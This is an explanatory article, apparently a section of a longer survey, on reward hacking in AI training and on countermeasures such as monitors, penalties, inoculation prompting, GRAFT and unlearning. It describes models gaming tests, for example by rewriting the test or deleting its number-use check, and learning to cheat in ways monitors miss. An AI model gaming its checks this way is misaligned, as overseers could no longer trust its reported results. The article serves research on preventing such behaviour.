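Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task to measure this. A model must combine a few given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. It submits two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks the solution, and earns the reward if the solution passes. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the test so that anything passes. The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of those, fewer than 200, were cheats.

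When eight models practised the task by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then trained the others on o4-mini's solutions before letting them practise. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, ended up cheating more than 96% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. In a further test, the researchers trained three small models on a fixed number of examples, varying the share that were cheats. The models began cheating later when that share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%.

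A monitor that catches only some cheats may not help much. If half of all episodes are cheats and the monitor removes one in five of them, 44% of the remaining episodes are still cheats. The remaining cheats may also be the kinds the monitor cannot recognise. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on six simple tasks and discarded every attempt that a monitor flagged. The model still cheated, almost always in ways the monitor missed.

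### Penalising the episode

Penalising a flagged episode does more than discarding it, because the penalty makes the flagged behaviour less likely. But as with penalties for wrong answers in maths, the lost probability shifts to whatever else the model is likely to do, which may be another way of cheating.

One of the tasks that Ward and colleagues used shows why. A model earns 1 point for correctly answering a question such as what colour a banana is. By mistake, the scoring also gives 0.1 for words such as "actually" and "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but not "indeed". Suppose a flagged answer loses a full point:

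- "A banana is yellow" earns 1.0.
- "A banana is actually yellow" earns 1.1 − 1 = 0.1.
- "A banana is indeed yellow" earns 1.1.

The model scores highest by always writing "indeed", and a larger penalty would not change that, because it would lower only the score for "actually".

Ward and colleagues found the same pattern in Countdown-Code with a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Their monitor caught every attempt in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes, but no other kind of cheating. Under a penalty, the model completely stopped replacing the test. On about 26% of its attempts, however, it cheated in a way the monitor missed, by deleting the part of the test that checks whether it used each number once. The size of the penalty made little difference.

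Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail in this way, and they did not measure how often such failures happen in ordinary training. A penalty works better when the monitor has no blind spot that the model can learn to exploit.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Developers can also keep the episode and change the request that comes before it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, did this in three steps:

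1. Take a training example in which the response contains the unwanted behaviour, such as a program that only passes the visible test.
2. Add an instruction to the request that asks for that behaviour, for example by telling the model to write a program that passes the visible test and nothing else.
3. Train the model on the altered example, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

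Asking a model to cheat during training can help prevent it from learning to cheat unasked. Wichers and colleagues suggest that if a model already cheats when told to, it has little left to learn from an example of cheating on request. The arithmetic of gradient steps supports this. Training on an answer that had probability p raises the answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. If the model would cheat with probability 0.05 after the ordinary request and 0.90 after the altered one, the altered request cuts that factor from 0.95 to 0.10. The character hypothesis suggests another reason. A program that fails on new inputs is evidence that its author cheats if the user wanted a working program, but if the user asked for one that fails, it shows only that the author follows instructions.

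Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four settings:

- **Coding.** They trained a Qwen model on programs with the expected answer written in. Inoculation made it cheat less and solve more problems. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, although every example was a cheat.
- **Restaurant reviews.** They trained a Llama model to score reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. The instruction told the model to score such reviews higher. When the researchers reversed the pattern in the test data, the best instruction restored most of the accuracy that the misleading data had cost.
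- **Maths with a confident user.** In the training data, the user always proposed the right answer and the assistant always agreed. A Gemma model learned from this to agree with wrong answers too. Most instructions to behave as though the user was right reduced this habit, often with a small loss of accuracy in maths.
- **Online arguments.** They trained a Qwen model on replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five instructions reduced abuse by more than a request for politeness at the time of use did, and the replies became slightly more persuasive.

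The method can be sensitive to wording. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that makes the untrained model misbehave most. Across four tests, the correlation between how much misbehaviour an instruction caused and how well it worked as an inoculation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90, so the guide is useful but unreliable. The developer also has to know in advance which behaviour to ask for. Longer training seemed to weaken the effect in some settings, and two of the six models became more willing to follow instructions that asked for bad behaviour.

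Some of the benefit may not depend on what the instruction means. Africa and Holmes cite an argument by Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke that a model may associate what it learns with any fixed prompt used in training, and so show less of it when the prompt is removed. This can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions, such as one not to write in C#, worked much worse in the coding experiment.

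Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation only in training on written examples, but developers have since used it in reinforcement learning. According to one prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), the developers want to find weaknesses in their training tasks, so reward hacking is "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The paper also reports that training a model on synthetic documents instead did not inoculate it against the emergent misalignment that reward hacking can cause. Africa and Holmes write that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

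### Confining the lesson

Ward and colleagues' method is called GRAFT, short for Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning. It lets the model learn to cheat, but tries to store the cheating where the developer can later cut it out:

1. Freeze the original model and add two new sets of parameters to every layer, a *retain* set and a *forget* set.
2. Have the model attempt tasks with both sets switched on, and have a monitor read each attempt.
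3. If the monitor does not flag an attempt, use it to update both sets.
4. If the monitor flags an attempt, use it to update only the forget set, at double strength.
5. Now and then, train the model with only the retain set switched on, ideally on tasks where cheating is impossible.
6. After training, delete the forget set.

The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gets no more reward for cheats the monitor misses than for cheats it flags. Without the double strength in step 4, flagged cheats would change the model less than unflagged ones, which would work like a weak penalty for being flagged.

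In Countdown-Code, the model used the trick that the monitor could detect on up to 38% of attempts before the researchers deleted the forget set. After the deletion, it cheated on 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning began. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the share of problems it solved rose by roughly 16 percentage points, although the paper's appendix gives 60.2% before and 79.2% after, a rise of 19 points. A model that had the same two sets of parameters but was trained without separating flagged attempts still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the researchers deleted one set.

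Surprisingly, cheating that the monitor never flagged also disappeared. Ward and colleagues offer three possible reasons. A model that already earns the reward by one trick has little to gain from discovering others. The forget set may make all kinds of cheating more likely while it is switched on, so that the retain set learns little from unflagged cheats, much as in inoculation. Or the forget set may absorb most of the learning from those cheats, because it already contains the relevant features. In Countdown-Code, the first reason seems to be enough, since the model never took up the other tricks. But it cannot explain the results of a further experiment, in which a larger model learned from a fixed set of examples and could not explore.

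In that experiment, half the examples were cheats, and the researchers marked only a fifth of those. After GRAFT, the model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when told to. A model trained only on honest examples cheated on about 30% of the tasks when told to. Ward and colleagues note that a developer may not want a model to ignore such an instruction. Without the instruction, models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the researchers trained only one model with each method, so it is hard to say which method was best.

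GRAFT also has drawbacks. Honest attempts update both sets, so some of the skill may end up in the forget set and be removed with it, and GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. If the model comes to cheat on every attempt, it produces no honest work to learn from. GRAFT had no advantage over inoculation in a version of Countdown-Code where only half the problems allowed cheating. The monitors in all the reinforcement learning experiments followed simple rules. Developers may want to use language models as monitors instead, and these could make different mistakes.

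### Hiding and deleting

Inoculation leaves the unwanted behaviour in the model but ties it to a condition that is not supposed to arise in ordinary use, while GRAFT tries to remove the behaviour altogether. Africa and Holmes compared the two on three openly available models, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo, with 27 to 32 billion weights.

If every harmful example follows the same instruction, the model may tie the wanted behaviour to that instruction along with the unwanted one. The researchers therefore supplemented inoculation with clean examples, which in the sports task showed the history without the recklessness or the instruction. With no treatment, 94.5% of Gemma's answers in that task included some history. Plain inoculation cut this to 14.3%, and adding the clean examples raised it to 77.0%.

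They also tested their own method, which replaces the written instruction with a new token. They first train the token to stand for the bad behaviour, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the behaviour and one without. They remove the token before anyone uses the model. The aim is to tie the behaviour to something users cannot write.

The table gives the results for Gemma. In the coding task, leakage is the percentage of new problems for which the model wrote the expected answer into its program, and retention is the percentage it solved correctly. In the sports task, leakage is the average danger of the advice, rescaled to 0–100, and retention is the percentage of answers that included history.

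| Treatment | Coding: leakage | Coding: retention | Sports: leakage | Sports: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 0.0 | 76.9 | 94.5 |
| Inoculation plus clean examples | 5.3 | 67.0 | 12.4 | 77.0 |
| Invented token plus clean examples | 5.4 | 62.8 | 12.0 | 89.2 |
| GRAFT | 2.3 | 32.3 | 7.9 | 12.7 |

Without treatment, cheating displaced honest coding entirely. GRAFT had the lowest leakage in both tasks, but it kept only about half as much coding ability as inoculation did and very little of the history. The harmful examples also taught the wanted behaviour, so deleting the forget set removed some of that behaviour too. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the model could learn the skill from honest attempts, which also updated the retain set.

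Which result is better depends on how bad the leaked behaviour is. In the coding task, a developer who chose GRAFT over inoculation would avoid 3 cheating programs in every 100 and give up about 35 correct ones. That is worthwhile only if a cheating program does more than about 12 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A cheating program probably doesn't do that much harm in a student's exercise, where someone can spot the error and try again, but a break-in to a stranger's computer could easily do more harm than 12 completed tasks do good.

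The comparison may be somewhat unfair to GRAFT, because Africa and Holmes marked every harmful example, whereas Ward and colleagues designed GRAFT for monitors that miss some. GRAFT was also harder to train, and it failed completely with Qwen on the coding task. With OLMo, though, GRAFT had better retention than the invented token. In the sports task, 75.7% of OLMo's answers included history after GRAFT, against 48.8% with the invented token. On financial advice, the figures were 94.2% and 26.5%.

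Africa and Holmes report several failures of their method besides OLMo's loss of the history. On the maths task with a confident user, Qwen agreed with wrong answers 27.4% of the time with the invented token, hardly less than the 29.8% with no treatment, while inoculation with clean examples reduced this to 17.7%. OLMo agreed slightly more often with the token than with no treatment. When the researchers trained OLMo on abusive replies, its average harassment score was 19.7 out of 100 with the token and 8.8 with no treatment. Inoculation did no better there, but GRAFT lowered the score to 4.5. Leakage also varied with the choice of token, from 4% to 14% across four tokens trained in the same way for Qwen's coding task, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick a good one in advance.

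Hiding a behaviour can be an advantage if some people have a legitimate use for it. Africa and Holmes give the example of knowledge about cyberattacks, which a developer might want to keep for trusted users. But a hidden behaviour is still in the model, and the developer has to keep it out of reach as long as anyone uses the model. If nobody should have access to the behaviour, or if the developer plans to publish the weights, deletion is safer, even if the model loses some skill.

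### Removing a lesson after training

Sometimes a developer discovers a bad lesson only after training is over. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. It involves the same compromise between leakage and retention, and in 2026 it is still unreliable. Researchers are still working on basic problems, such as preserving knowledge close to what a model is supposed to forget (*RA²*, 2026) and making the removal last (*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, 2026). *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) offers a benchmark for whether supposedly forgotten facts still come out when a model reasons in several steps. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, and *TULIP* (2026) cites a conference paper from the same year titled "Unlearning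 isn't deletion". Nadaf's results also suggest that a developer should act early, since three different edits to the weights after harmful training all failed to remove the tendency to broad misalignment. Unlearning may even cause harm, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites research that links unlearning to emergent misalignment.
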